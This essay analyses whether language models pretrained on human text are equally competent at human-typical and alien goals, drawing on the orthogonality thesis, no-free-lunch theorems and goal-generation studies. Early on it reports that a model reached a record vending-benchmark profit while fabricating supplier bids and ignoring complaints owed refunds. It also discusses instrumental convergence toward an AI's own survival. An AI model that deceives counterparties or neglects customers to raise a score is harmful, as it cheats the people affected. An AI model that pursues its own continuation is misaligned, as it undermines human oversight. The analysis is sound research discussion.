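# Whether training on human data limits an AI's competence to human-like goals

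## The orthogonality thesis and the evidence from pretrained models

Large language models learn mostly from text people wrote, and developers then apply them to tasks as different as translation, programming and bookkeeping. It is an open question whether the skills models learn from this text would serve any goal equally well or would best serve the goals people already have.

Suppose an operator asks a model to run a small shop for profit, then asks the same model to run the same shop so that each day's receipts, counted in cents, add up to a prime number. Shopkeepers have always pursued profit and have written a great deal about how to get it, while almost no one can have run a shop for the sake of prime totals. Yet the prime task is not obviously harder. If the shop takes about $300 in a day, or 30,000 cents, roughly one in ten whole numbers near the total is prime, so a manager who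 can shift the price of the last sale by ten or twenty cents should hit a prime on most days. If a model ran the shop well for profit and badly for primes, the arithmetic alone would hardly explain the difference.

A benchmark already exists for the profit half of the contrast. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers who may be adversarial, and handles failed deliveries and refund requests. The main score is the final money balance, averaged over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported a record mean balance of $11,182 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which reached it while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Both the pursuit of profit and these shabby tactics have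 a long human history.

### What the thesis claims and why it matters

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the view that, at least in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which does not imply wisdom or decency. His deliberately bizarre examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and one whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

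Bostrom borrows a subtler case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, because the man could still be very good at planning, and the thesis is only about that kind of ability.

The orthogonality thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that wants to be stupid and can modify itself may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* allows for such exceptions by defending the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong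 defends this thesis by spelling out what denying it would involve. Someone who thinks that efficient agents cannot have some goal G must hold that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a capable system to follow G, and also that a rich human society could not achieve G even if it were highly motivated to. Armstrong thinks the claim about human society contradicts everything we know about human nature, and it is hard to see why people with enough at stake could not organise themselves around almost any achievable end.

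In arguments about AI risk, the thesis counters the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is good and then do it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* lists two propositions that depend on it: people can build a nice AI, and if they bungle the attempt, the AI will not decide to be nice anyway. Armstrong writes that, for designers, the thesis is mainly relevant as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom pairs it with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek some of the same intermediate things, including their own survival. Together, the two claims allow for a highly capable AI that is indifferent to people and has good reasons to keep itself running.

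Critics object more to how the thesis is used than to its truth. A footnote in *The Superintelligent Will* says that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that any given goal would be easy to install. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says such arguments establish only a very weak claim, and that "orthogonality" is a poor name for it. Belrose (2024) is harsher in *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom*, and in the discussion under a copy of that post accuses Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* of sliding from the possibility of dangerous goals to their probability.

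The dispute about possibility and probability is mostly about which goals an AI will end up with. The shop example raises the separate question of how well an AI could pursue a goal once it had one. A paperclip-style catastrophe requires one system to have both a strange goal and great competence. If actual models became less competent as their goals became less human, a paperclip maximiser built from such a model would be less capable than the thought experiment assumes. This would be only partly reassuring, because human goals include conquest and fraud, and a model that could competently pursue only human-like goals could still pursue those.

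### How developers give a model a task

Bostrom wrote in 2012 about AI in general. The question now arises about systems that are first pretrained on human data.

In pretraining, a program cuts an enormous body of text into short pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then looks up the actual next token and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

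penalty = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one hundredth. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Nothing in the procedure is specific to shops or profit, but much human writing records people trying to get things done. A model that has captured how a shopkeeper's aims shape the next decision will therefore predict the next line of a shopkeeper's diary better than one that has not.

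Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Janus' Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes using one in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and notes that such a model is not a goal-directed agent unless completing the text counts as a goal. This observation helps separate the training objective, which is always prediction, from the objectives that appear in the text and that the model can be made to act on.

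Developers mainly use prompting and post-training to get the behaviour they want from a pretrained model. Prompting means writing an input that calls for that behaviour. For example, they might give the model the opening of a log kept by an expert shop manager, with the manager's aim stated at the top, and let the model continue it. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and developers can give it a new aim by changing one sentence. Post-training changes the parameters. Developers may train the model on examples of good responses, or they may let it attempt a task, score the attempts, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call this second method outcome-based reinforcement learning when the score depends only on the result, such as the final bank balance. Chat assistants are base models that have been post-trained, and their users direct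 them further by prompting.

### The argument from breadth

Bostrom reasoned about possible minds, but the range of things a single pretrained model can do has encouraged a different, empirical argument.

1. One pretrained model can be directed at many objectives at little extra cost.
2. Those objectives are a fair sample of all objectives.
3. So the model's competence does not depend on the goal.

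Premise 1 is well supported, as it is close to the definition of a foundation model. In the lecture slides *Foundation Models*, Moneta (2026) quotes a Stanford group's 2021 definition of the term as a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. Moneta adds that starting from the pretrained model should give better results than training from scratch, especially when there are few labelled examples. The claim of "little extra cost" is most secure for prompting and less secure for post-training, where the cost depends on how much the base model can already do.

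*Orthogonality is expensive*, a blog post by a researcher who signs as Beren, helps clarify what kind of independence premise 1 describes. Orthogonality in design means that engineers could construct an AI for any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that one finished AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. A planner with three separate parts would have the runtime kind: a world model to predict consequences, a reward function to rank them, and a search procedure to find the plan with the best consequences. The other two parts would still work if the reward function were replaced. Beren argues that this flexibility is inefficient because the system must keep information that is useless for its present goal in case another goal needs it. A system trained from the start on a single reward learns only what is relevant to that reward and cannot recover the rest.

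A model that takes its goal from a prompt looks like a flexible planner, and it has retained information that is useful for many goals. But that information comes from human writing, and people record what matters to them. Writing about shops, for example, covers margins and suppliers but almost never the prime factors of the day's takings. If a model were given a goal that involved those prime factors, it could easily fill the gap with a little number theory, which people have also written down. For other unusual goals, the missing information might be harder to fill in.

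The dispute is over premise 2. The argument needs "fair sample" to mean only that a model would do about as well on an objective nobody has ever thought of as on an equally difficult one that developers have tried. The term cannot mean a random draw from all possible objectives, since there is no agreed way to make such a draw. The way tasks are chosen for testing gives little reason to assume such equal performance. Somebody usually wants the task done, or at least finds it interesting, and somebody can say what success looks like. The same human interests shaped the text that the model learned from, so it may do better on the tested tasks than on equally difficult ones nobody has thought of.

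The weakness shows in simple probability. Let E be the observation that a model does well at a great many tasks people care about. If competence is fully general, E is likely. If competence extends only to goals of human kinds, E is just as likely. So

P(E | general competence) / P(E | limited competence) ≈ 1

and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds between two hypotheses where they were. More benchmarks of the usual sort, however impressive the scores, will not help much. A success would count for more if the limited hypothesis had predicted a failure.

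None of this undermines Bostrom's own thesis. Arbital's article explicitly defines orthogonality as the claim that, for each goal, the space of possible designs contains at least one agent that pursues it, not that every architecture or method of construction could produce one. It also distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one, in which the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the task itself. If language models turned out to be clumsy with inhuman goals, some other machine might still pursue them well. Equal competence with all goals would support the thesis, though the thesis doesn't depend on language models.

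### The rival claim

The main alternative to the conclusion in step 3 comes from a reader's short comment on *Orthogonality is expensive*. The reader suggests that foundation models have a more limited type of orthogonality, in that they are good at pursuing "any goal that's plausible under the training distribution", meaning any goal that humans would plausibly have. The reader allows for unspecified caveats and says the claim is most true of models without outcome-based reinforcement learning on top, but guesses that some of the orthogonality survives such training.

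The comment is a conjecture with no experiment to support it. It also equates the goals humans have with the goals described in the training text, and these may differ, since the text describes many goals that no human would plausibly have. For example, people have been writing about Bostrom's paperclip maximiser for years. Still, the comment is consistent with everything that supports premise 1 and denies only the inference from human goals to all goals.

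Belrose argues that "Knowledge and skills are not value-neutral", and that some goals are much harder than others to instil in an AI because the relevant training data are harder to find. This is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's view that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values. Armstrong thought it likely that designers could build most human goals into the first human-level AIs, because people understand those goals best and so would find them the easiest to try to implement. With pretraining, the advantage of human goals would come from the data rather than from designers' understanding. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the Stanford report on these systems, noted that some dialects and languages are hard to cover because they are short of data. This suggests that rare goals might also be hard to instil,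 but a model that is poor at a rare dialect lacks a means of expression, and it does not follow that it would be poor at pursuing a rare goal.

The no-free-lunch theorem of machine learning gives the rival claim only limited support. Beren attributes the drawbacks of flexibility to the theorem, and *On the Power of Foundation Models* (2023) uses it to conclude that a model without task-specific prior information cannot completely solve every task. The theorem shows that any learner will fail at some tasks, but not that it will fail at goals people find strange. A goal such as prime receipts has a perfectly regular structure that a learner can use.

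The best reason to doubt the rival claim is that people can competently pursue goals that mean nothing to them. An Arbital thought experiment involves aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip. People could work out how to make paperclips, while still meeting needs such as eating, without a new kind of intelligence. Human writing contains many examples of people pursuing arbitrary goals in games, wagers and paid work. A model trained on it might have learned to pursue arbitrary goals as generally as people do. In that case, "any goal that humans would plausibly have" covers nearly every goal, because a human could plausibly take on nearly any goal for a fee. The model might instead have learned a very large stock of ready responses to the goals people usually have (amortised optimisation), with fewer responses for goals that interest few people. Benchmarks of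 ordinary work do not distinguish between these two possibilities.

Asking a model to run a shop so that each day's takings are a prime number might test whether it can competently pursue a goal that isn't human-like, provided that the tester separates competence from inclination, meaning the goals a model tends to favour unprompted. The model might drift back to raising profit because most discussion of shops is about profit. It would then miss the primes even if it could have hit them every day, and the tester could not tell from the score alone whether it lacked the competence or the inclination.

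## What makes an objective human-typical, rare or alien

Running a shop so that its takings are a prime number is a strange aim, but it is easy to understand from a single sentence. Some objectives are much stranger. To test whether a model's competence falls as its goals become less human, a tester needs a way to sort goals by how human-typical they are, and a way to compare scores on goals as different as making a profit and reaching a prime number.

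### Five kinds of objective

The examples below run from the most familiar kind of objective to the least.

| Example | Do people pursue it? | Do people write about it? | Shortest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | Yes | Yes | A few words |
| Make as many paperclips as possible, whatever the cost | No | Yes | A few words |
| Make a shop's daily takings a prime number of cents | Almost never | Almost never | A sentence |
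| Raise the number that one particular neural network, with random internal settings, returns when it reads the shop's accounts | No | No | A program |
| Score well on a table that gives every possible set of accounts its own random number | No | No | The whole table |

Winning at chess is a human-typical objective, and the written record includes millions of games, many by strong players. The record on maximising paperclips consists of discussion, with hardly any accounts of someone pursuing the goal well. Prime takings have almost no written record, though the description uses only common words and a model should understand it easily.

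A programmer can define the neural network exactly in a few lines of code, but no one could easily describe what sort of accounts it rewards. To find out, a model would have to study the code, or submit accounts and watch the scores. The random table can't even be defined by a program shorter than itself, because knowing one entry doesn't help predict the next.

Nearly all possible objectives are like the random table. Suppose a shop stocks thirty products and sells between zero and nine of each in a day. There are 10³⁰ possible combinations of daily sales, and 2 to the power 10³⁰ possible objectives that count each combination as a success or a failure. Descriptions of up to a million characters, at eight bits a character, could pick out only about 2 to the power 8,000,000 of these objectives, a negligible fraction.

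An objective is human-typical, rare or alien only relative to a particular body of text at a particular time. If someone published a benchmark built on prime takings and a later model trained on the discussion of it, that model's training data would include descriptions of the goal, much as today's training data includes descriptions of paperclip maximizing.

An objective can be alien, meaning that no person would plausibly hold it for its own sake, without being unrepresented, meaning that the training data neither describe it nor show anyone pursuing it. The paperclip maximiser's goal, for example, is alien but much discussed. An objective can also be unrepresented without being alien. *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) mentions a man named Gareth Wild who set out to park in every space of one grocery store's car park. The aim is eccentric, but a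 person held it, and it may well have been missing from the written record until somebody reported it.

The difference between rare and alien goals matters for the rival claim that a model is good only at goals that are plausible under its training distribution. A model limited by its data might do better with paperclips than with a family's unrecorded party game, while a model limited to goals people could care about should do better with the party game. A test whose only strange goal is paperclips can't distinguish a model limited by its data from an unlimited one, because both would be expected to succeed.

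### Aim, means and notation

A task can also be unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to its aim (what counts as success). The means (the actions and know-how that success requires) may be rare, or the notation (the words or symbols used to state the task) may be.

Losing chess uses an ordinary board and pieces but changes the aim. A player wins by getting rid of all their pieces, and must capture whenever they can. People play this game and write about it, so its aim does appear in human data, though much less often than that of ordinary chess. If an objective is what the scorer rewards, the two games have nearly opposite objectives, though one could object that the aim is the same because players of both are trying to win under agreed rules. Because the scorer rewards something different, guarding one's pieces is often a mistake in losing chess, though it is a good habit in ordinary chess.

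A program in an obscure language usually has a familiar aim, such as adding two numbers, but achieves it by unusual means. Some deliberately awkward languages have only eight one-character commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells or change the number in a cell by one. To add two numbers, the program has to count one cell down to zero while counting another up. A programmer who knows only ordinary languages must work out a new method, so the means are rare as well as the notation. Only the notation would be new if a familiar solution could be made to work by mechanically substituting symbols.

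Tic-tac-toe can change its notation and nothing else. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised it as a game in which two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. The disguise works because the nine numbers fit into a grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
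| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Tic-tac-toe can be rewritten as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. When the numbers are arranged in a 3×3 magic square, every row, column and diagonal sums to 15, and no other set of three does, so claiming 5 is the same move as taking the centre square. Rada and Lisý also added 5 to every number, so that a winning set sums to 30, and wrote a version in which players cross a river in three jumps. The models they tested mostly played these versions about as well as ordinary tic-tac-toe.

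To test whether a model can pursue an unusual goal, a tester should change only the scoring rule and keep the actions and notation fixed. Success at the number game doesn't show that a model can pursue an alien goal, because the goal is still to win at tic-tac-toe. Failure in an obscure programming language doesn't show that strange goals are the problem either, since the notation is also unfamiliar. The shop comes close to a fair test, because a tester could keep the same stock, till and suppliers whether the goal is profit or a prime total. But the prime goal also requires a skill that ordinary shopkeepers never practise, which is adjusting the day's last price to reach a prime.

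### A common scale for competence

A bank balance and a count of prime days have different units, so a tester can't compare them directly. One remedy is to measure how far the model gets from random behaviour towards the best result anyone has achieved. For an objective g,

competence on g = (model's score − random score) / (best known score − random score)

A model that does as well as random actions scores 0, and one that matches the best known result scores 1. If an operator asks for low takings and the model's score is negative, meaning it did worse than random actions, it may be pursuing high takings by default.

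As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model runs the same simulated shop for 100 days under each of two instructions. One is to take in more than $300 a day, and the other is to finish each day on a prime number of cents. On some days the last sale has a fixed price, so even the best manager would miss the prime target on many days.

| Invented results, in successful days out of 100 | More than $300 | Prime total |
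|---|---|---|
| Random manager | 40 | 10 |
| Best known manager | 90 | 60 |
| Model | 80 | 50 |
| Competence | (80 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.8 | (50 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.8 |

The model succeeds on 30 fewer days with primes, but so do a random manager and the best one. After adjusting for how hard primes are to hit, the model is equally competent at both goals, so its lower raw score isn't evidence of a weakness for strange goals. Equal raw scores can also hide a difference in competence. If the model had managed 50 days under both instructions, its competence would have been 0.2 for the ordinary goal and 0.8 for the strange one.

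The formula adjusts for luck and for the highest achievable score, but not for how hard it is to score well. Two objectives might have the same random score and the same best score, even though the first sensible idea works for one and the other needs a long calculation. To compare them fairly, a tester would want a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on human data, such as the number of attempts a simple search program needs to get halfway from the random score to the best one. Competence skew is then a fall in competence as objectives of equal difficulty become rarer in the data. If the search program needed equally many attempts for both shop goals and the model scored 0.8 for profit and 0.5 for primes, the drop of 0.3 would be evidence of skew.

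The "best known" score is the weakest part of this test. Far more people have worked on making shops profitable than on making their takings prime numbers. If the best known score for primes is too low, dividing by it would make the model look better at primes than it is, which could hide a real skew. The tester could reduce this problem by using the same amount of computation to develop a specialised solution for each goal, then measuring the model against those solutions.

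### Why no agent can do equally well at everything

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a result that rules out defining a fully general agent as one with the same high competence on every objective.

They consider a finite set of options and a finite set of possible scores. An objective assigns a score to each option. A search method tests one option, sees its score, and uses everything it has seen so far to choose an untested option to try next. Wolpert and Macready compare methods after the same number of tests, over every possible assignment of scores to options. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates the result in a form that amounts to this:

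Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) is the same for every A

Here f runs over all objectives, m is the number of tests, A is the search method, and E(Φ) is the method's average performance by any measure Φ. Every search method, including random choice, has the same total performance across all objectives.

For example, suppose three boxes each contain either a prize or nothing, which allows eight arrangements, and a player may open two boxes to find at least one prize. Whichever boxes the player chooses, the first is empty in four of the eight arrangements, and the second is also empty in two of those four. So every strategy fails in two arrangements and succeeds in six. Seeing inside the first box doesn't help the player choose the second, because when all eight arrangements count equally, the contents of one box carry no information about the others.

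Over all objectives, then, a method that always moves towards better scores has no advantage over one that always moves towards worse scores, a comparison that Wolpert uses himself. The consequence for the competence formula follows in a few steps. Suppose an agent had the same competence c on every objective. Its lead over random choice on each objective would then be

agent's score − random score = c × (best known score − random score)

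The left side sums to zero over all objectives, because the theorem gives the agent and random choice the same total. The bracket on the right is never negative and is often positive, so its sum is more than zero. The equation therefore holds only if c is 0, which means that an agent equally competent at all objectives does no better than chance on any of them.

This theorem does not directly cover an agent that follows instructions. The search methods Wolpert and Macready studied learn about an objective only by testing options, whereas a model that reads "make the takings prime" can work out in advance which totals will count. But almost no objectives have a description short enough to give to a model. For the others, a model could learn only from the scores of the options it tests, as the search methods do.

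Mathematicians have found limits to the theorem. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that it fails for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. This matters little for AI systems because, as Wolpert and Macready point out, digital computers work with finite sets. A more important limit concerns the equal weighting of objectives. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* works out exactly which other weightings would give the same result and finds that the conditions for this can't generally be expected to hold. This doesn't conflict with Wolpert's position, because he treats the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and explicitly declines to recommend it as a picture of the world. He argues that in practice a method does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it meets.

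"Arbitrary goal" therefore has to mean something narrower than "any objective". A reasonable reading is any objective that someone can define briefly enough to give to the agent, and on which some known method can do better than chance. Paperclips, losing chess and prime takings all qualify, and so does the neural network, if a search program can raise its score. Random tables don't qualify, and neither do goals that are easy to state but hopeless to pursue, which Arbital also excludes from its orthogonality thesis. Its example is making a certain cryptographic code, computed from the quantum state of the universe, equal zero as often as possible.

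With this meaning, the theorem gives the rival claim little support, since an agent's successes could be offset entirely by failures on random tables, which nobody will ever ask it to pursue. Wolpert and Macready do add that a method benefits from the structure of real problems only if it reflects that particular structure. A pretrained model gets its structure from human text, which describes both how the world works and what people want from it. In a shop, knowing how prices affect sales helps with nearly any goal, while knowing what shopkeepers want helps with far fewer.

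### Which goals people invent

Davidson and colleagues used play to study how much of the narrower set people's own goals occupy. They put volunteers in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and household objects, and asked each volunteer to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They translated the 98 usable games by hand into short programs. Each program computes a score from a record of what a player did in the room, so it defines the game's objective exactly.

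The games people proposed reflect a good deal of unspoken common sense. People proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks, and a few proposed throwing blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls or throwing the laptop. Of the 126 distinct patterns in the programs, the five most common made up almost half of all uses, and 63 appeared only once.

To model what makes a game human-like, Davidson and colleagues gave each program g a score

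f(g) = θ · φ(g)

where φ(g) is a list of 89 measured features, such as the program's size and whether its parts refer to one another, and θ is a list of weights. They needed bad examples to learn the weights from, so they took each human game, deleted a random part of its program, and let the grammar fill the hole at random. Doing this 1,024 times per game gave 100,352 damaged games. The learning procedure adjusted the weights until the human games tended to score above the damaged ones.

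Next, they divided the space of games into 2,000 cells, by features such as how many kinds of throwing or stacking a game involves, and searched for the highest-scoring game in each cell. The 98 human games fell into just 47 cells, leaving 1,953 (97.65%) with no human game.

That percentage is weak evidence, because 98 games could fill at most 98 cells, leaving at least 95% empty however inventive the volunteers were. Ratings from a separate group of 100 people are better evidence. Their ratings showed no significant difference between human games and computer-generated games from the same cells, but they judged generated games from empty cells to be less human-like, harder to understand and less fun to play. They did so even though the search had already picked the most human-like games from those cells. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), a preprint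 of the same study, reports that games sampled directly from the grammar reached few of the cells and scored low on human-likeness.

The most useful result for the question of competence skew may be that the raters did not judge the games from empty cells to be significantly harder or easier than the human ones. If that holds up, a tester could have a model play pairs of games that differ in human-likeness but not in difficulty, and measure its success with the scoring programs. The evidence is only suggestive so far, because the raters worked from written descriptions without playing, often disagreed with one another, and saw just 30 games of each type.

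Even the least human-like of these games are not very alien. Davidson and colleagues built their programming language around the volunteers' ideas, so every game in the space is made from human ideas. In one game from an empty cell, the player throws dodgeballs and puts credit cards or CDs into a bin, and the score is the number of balls in the bin multiplied by the number of cards or discs. The rule is odd, but a child might come up with it.

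The space also leaves out some very ordinary human goals. Davidson and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. No one can calculate a model's competence at this goal without first deciding what doing well means.

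## How learning from people could tie skill to their goals

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what an author wrote next, whether or not it was a good idea. If a beginner in a recorded chess game is about to blunder, the best prediction is the blunder. A pretrained model may therefore play better or worse depending on who seems to be playing, and may be able to play much better than it usually does. This is one way competence could depend on the goal, because some goals have many skilled followers who leave records and others have few or none.

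### A crowd of authors

One way to picture a text predictor is as a weighted mixture of the people who might have written the text. Each possible author has a goal g and a level of skill k, and

p(action | context) = Σ p(g, k | context) · π_g,k(action | state)

The sum runs over every combination of goal g and skill k. The context is the text so far, and the state is the situation it describes, such as a position on a chessboard. The first factor, p(g, k | context), is the probability that the author has that goal and skill, given the context. The second, π_g,k(action | state), is the probability that an author with that goal and skill would take the action in that state.

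The idea comes from Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) and from the pseudonymous writer janus, whose account of language models as simulators of many characters is the subject of the Astral Codex Ten essay. Andreas describes authors by their beliefs and desires, and the formula adds skill.

Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, without labels showing which type of author wrote each one. A simple readout of the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he started the network in the average state for the first type of author,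 it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

### Ten right choices

To see how a mixture could tie skill to goals, suppose a task takes ten choices in a row, each with one right and one wrong option, and a single mistake ruins it. Skilled authors choose correctly 95% of the time, so they complete the task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599. Unskilled authors choose at random, so they succeed with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

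Suppose two such tasks are equally difficult but serve different aims. One aim is common, and 60% of the authors who have it are skilled. The other is rare, and only 10% of those who have it are skilled.

| Invented example | Common aim | Rare aim |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled share of authors | 60% | 10% |
| Success when the model imitates all of them | 0.6 × 0.599 + 0.4 × 0.001 ≈ 36% | 0.1 × 0.599 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 6% |
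| Success when the model imitates only the skilled | 60% | 60% |

The gap between 36% and 6% is a competence skew, since the two tasks are equally hard. (The 6% is also the model's coverage of the rare task, which affects how much further training the model would need.) But the model in this example has learned both skills perfectly well. It does worse at the rare task only because it usually imitates someone who is bad at it, and a prompt that made the author look like an expert would close the gap.

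The scores in the bottom row are equal on the assumption that the model learned the rare experts' methods as thoroughly as the common experts' methods. That's generous, because if a million authors had the common aim and a hundred had the rare one, the model would have 600,000 experts to learn from in the first group and ten in the second.

The example also assumes that the model samples its choices in proportion to their probabilities. A model that always takes the likelier option would behave quite differently. Its probability for the right first choice is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 with the common aim and 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.545 with the rare one. Both are above one half because the unskilled authors choose at random and so favor neither option overall. The model would therefore get all ten choices right for both aims. If the unskilled authors instead share a misconception and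 choose correctly only 40% of the time, the two probabilities become 0.73 and 0.455. The model would then still get every choice right for the common aim, but it would go wrong from the first choice for the rare one.

Mistakes in the text so far also change the mixture. An unskilled author is ten times as likely as a skilled one to choose wrongly (0.5 against 0.05), so one wrong choice divides the odds of skill by ten. With the common aim, the probability of skill would fall from 60% to 13%. After making one mistake, a model should therefore assign a higher probability to further mistakes.

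### Prompting for an expert

Prompts can shift the weight a real model gives to different kinds of writer, at least to some extent. Andreas reviews results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave away the answers, so the model must already have had some knowledge that it didn't use by default.

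Chess gives a more direct test, because game results measure skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small models to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million human games, without giving them the rules. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, scored 69.6% against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, counting a draw as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, its score fell to 16.7%.

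Karvonen then tried to raise the model's skill by changing its internal activity. He averaged that activity over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. The difference roughly represents skill. Adding a little of it at every step raised the score after random openings to 43.2%, recovering 26.5 of the 52.9 points lost. In ordinary games, the score rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. One explanation he offers is that the model took the random moves as a sign of weak players and so predicted weak play. He checked this with a separate readout trained to tell strong players from weak ones, which classed 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low in skill.

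The remaining gap between 43.2% and 69.6% is hard to interpret, because random openings can leave either side far ahead, which would pull any player's score towards 50%, and Karvonen gives no score for a player of fixed strength from the same positions. But the improvement alone shows that much of the missing skill was still in the model.

The goal in all these games was to win at chess, so the experiment showed suppressed skill but didn't test strange goals. Strange goals could suppress skill in the same way, though. A model told to make a shop's takings a prime number might continue the instruction as if it opened a joke or a story about a crank, and so run the shop badly. Before concluding that a model lacks a skill, a tester should try making the context look like an expert's work, or adding a skill direction as Karvonen did.

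### When no author had the aim

Neither remedy is sure to work for an aim that no author had. In a strict mixture, p(g, k | context) is then zero at every level of skill. The share of authors with that aim who are skilled is therefore undefined, and there are no such experts for a prompt to give more weight to.

If a prompt introduced the log of an expert at making a shop's daily takings a prime number, a model that was strictly a mixture of human authors would have to imitate the nearest real ones. These might be shopkeepers who want profit, puzzle enthusiasts, or novelists inventing an eccentric. A model that copied the expert shopkeeper would manage the shop well but hit a prime only by luck, on about one day in ten.

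Unlike a strict mixture, a real network represents all its authors with one set of parameters, and it can produce sensible text for a combination that wasn't in its training data. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins by introducing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to work out what else someone with this belief would think, although hardly anyone holds it. The formula doesn't predict how well a network will do this for a goal missing from its training data. That depends on whether the network stores skill as separate habits for separate goals or in parts that it can recombine.

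### Habits and search

Researchers call the use of learned habits amortised optimisation. The agent does the heavy computation during training, and afterwards maps each situation directly to an action. In direct optimisation, the agent searches for whatever scores best on its objective when it acts.

Suppose the goal is for the shop's total takings, in cents, to be a prime number. The shop has taken 29,500 cents and has one sale left, of an item that usually costs $4.99. A manager acting from habit charges $4.99 and finishes on 29,999 cents, which is not prime because it equals 131 × 229. A manager who searches tries one price after another and finds that $5.11 gives 30,011, which is prime. When the goal changes from profit to primes, the manager who searches only has to change the test applied to each price, while the manager who relies on habit has to learn a new habit, because the old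 one contains nothing about primes.

*Orthogonality is expensive* argues that AI systems lean towards habits because full planning at every step takes so much computation. Relying on habits makes an agent less flexible, since habits learned under one reward may be very bad under another. Beren considers this a good tradeoff for an agent that will only ever do one task or a few similar ones.

When an agent has many goals, a model of the world can take less memory than habits. In a hypothetical world with 1,000 situations and ten possible actions in each, a table of habits for one goal has 1,000 entries, giving the best action in each situation. A model of the world has 10,000 entries, giving the result of every action, and using it to look three actions ahead means checking 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sequences for every decision. For one goal, habits take less memory and less computation. For a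 hundred goals, habits need 100,000 entries, while the model still needs 10,000 and a short statement of each goal. The model then takes far less memory, although searching it is no faster.

Pretraining is closer to the case with a hundred goals, because a model has to predict people who want many different things. It would save capacity by learning once how prices affect sales and using that for every writer who owns a shop. This is a reason to expect goals to share some knowledge, though Beren's point about computation still stands. He thinks real systems fall between pure habit and full flexibility, and leaves open how steep the trade-off is.

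A language model is also limited in how it can search. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but planning algorithms often need a branching search of no fixed length, which Andreas says such a network can't in general approximate. A model can get around this by writing out intermediate steps, such as a list of candidate prices and a check on each one. Andreas notes that these steps take up space the model also needs for describing its situation and aims. They work well for choosing the last price of the day, where the options are few and easy to check. They would help less if the model had to choose among thousands of business plans and tended to propose only profitable ones.

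### What a strange aim can borrow

Most of what a skilled person does would also serve other goals, but the mixture treats each author's skill as indivisible, so competence at goals no author has seems impossible. A shopkeeper who wants the shop's takings to be a prime number still needs stock, customers, honest suppliers and accurate accounts. Someone who wants to maximise paperclips needs money, information about wire and machines, and a plan. If Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, a model that learned from people how to get such things could use that skill for goals no person has.

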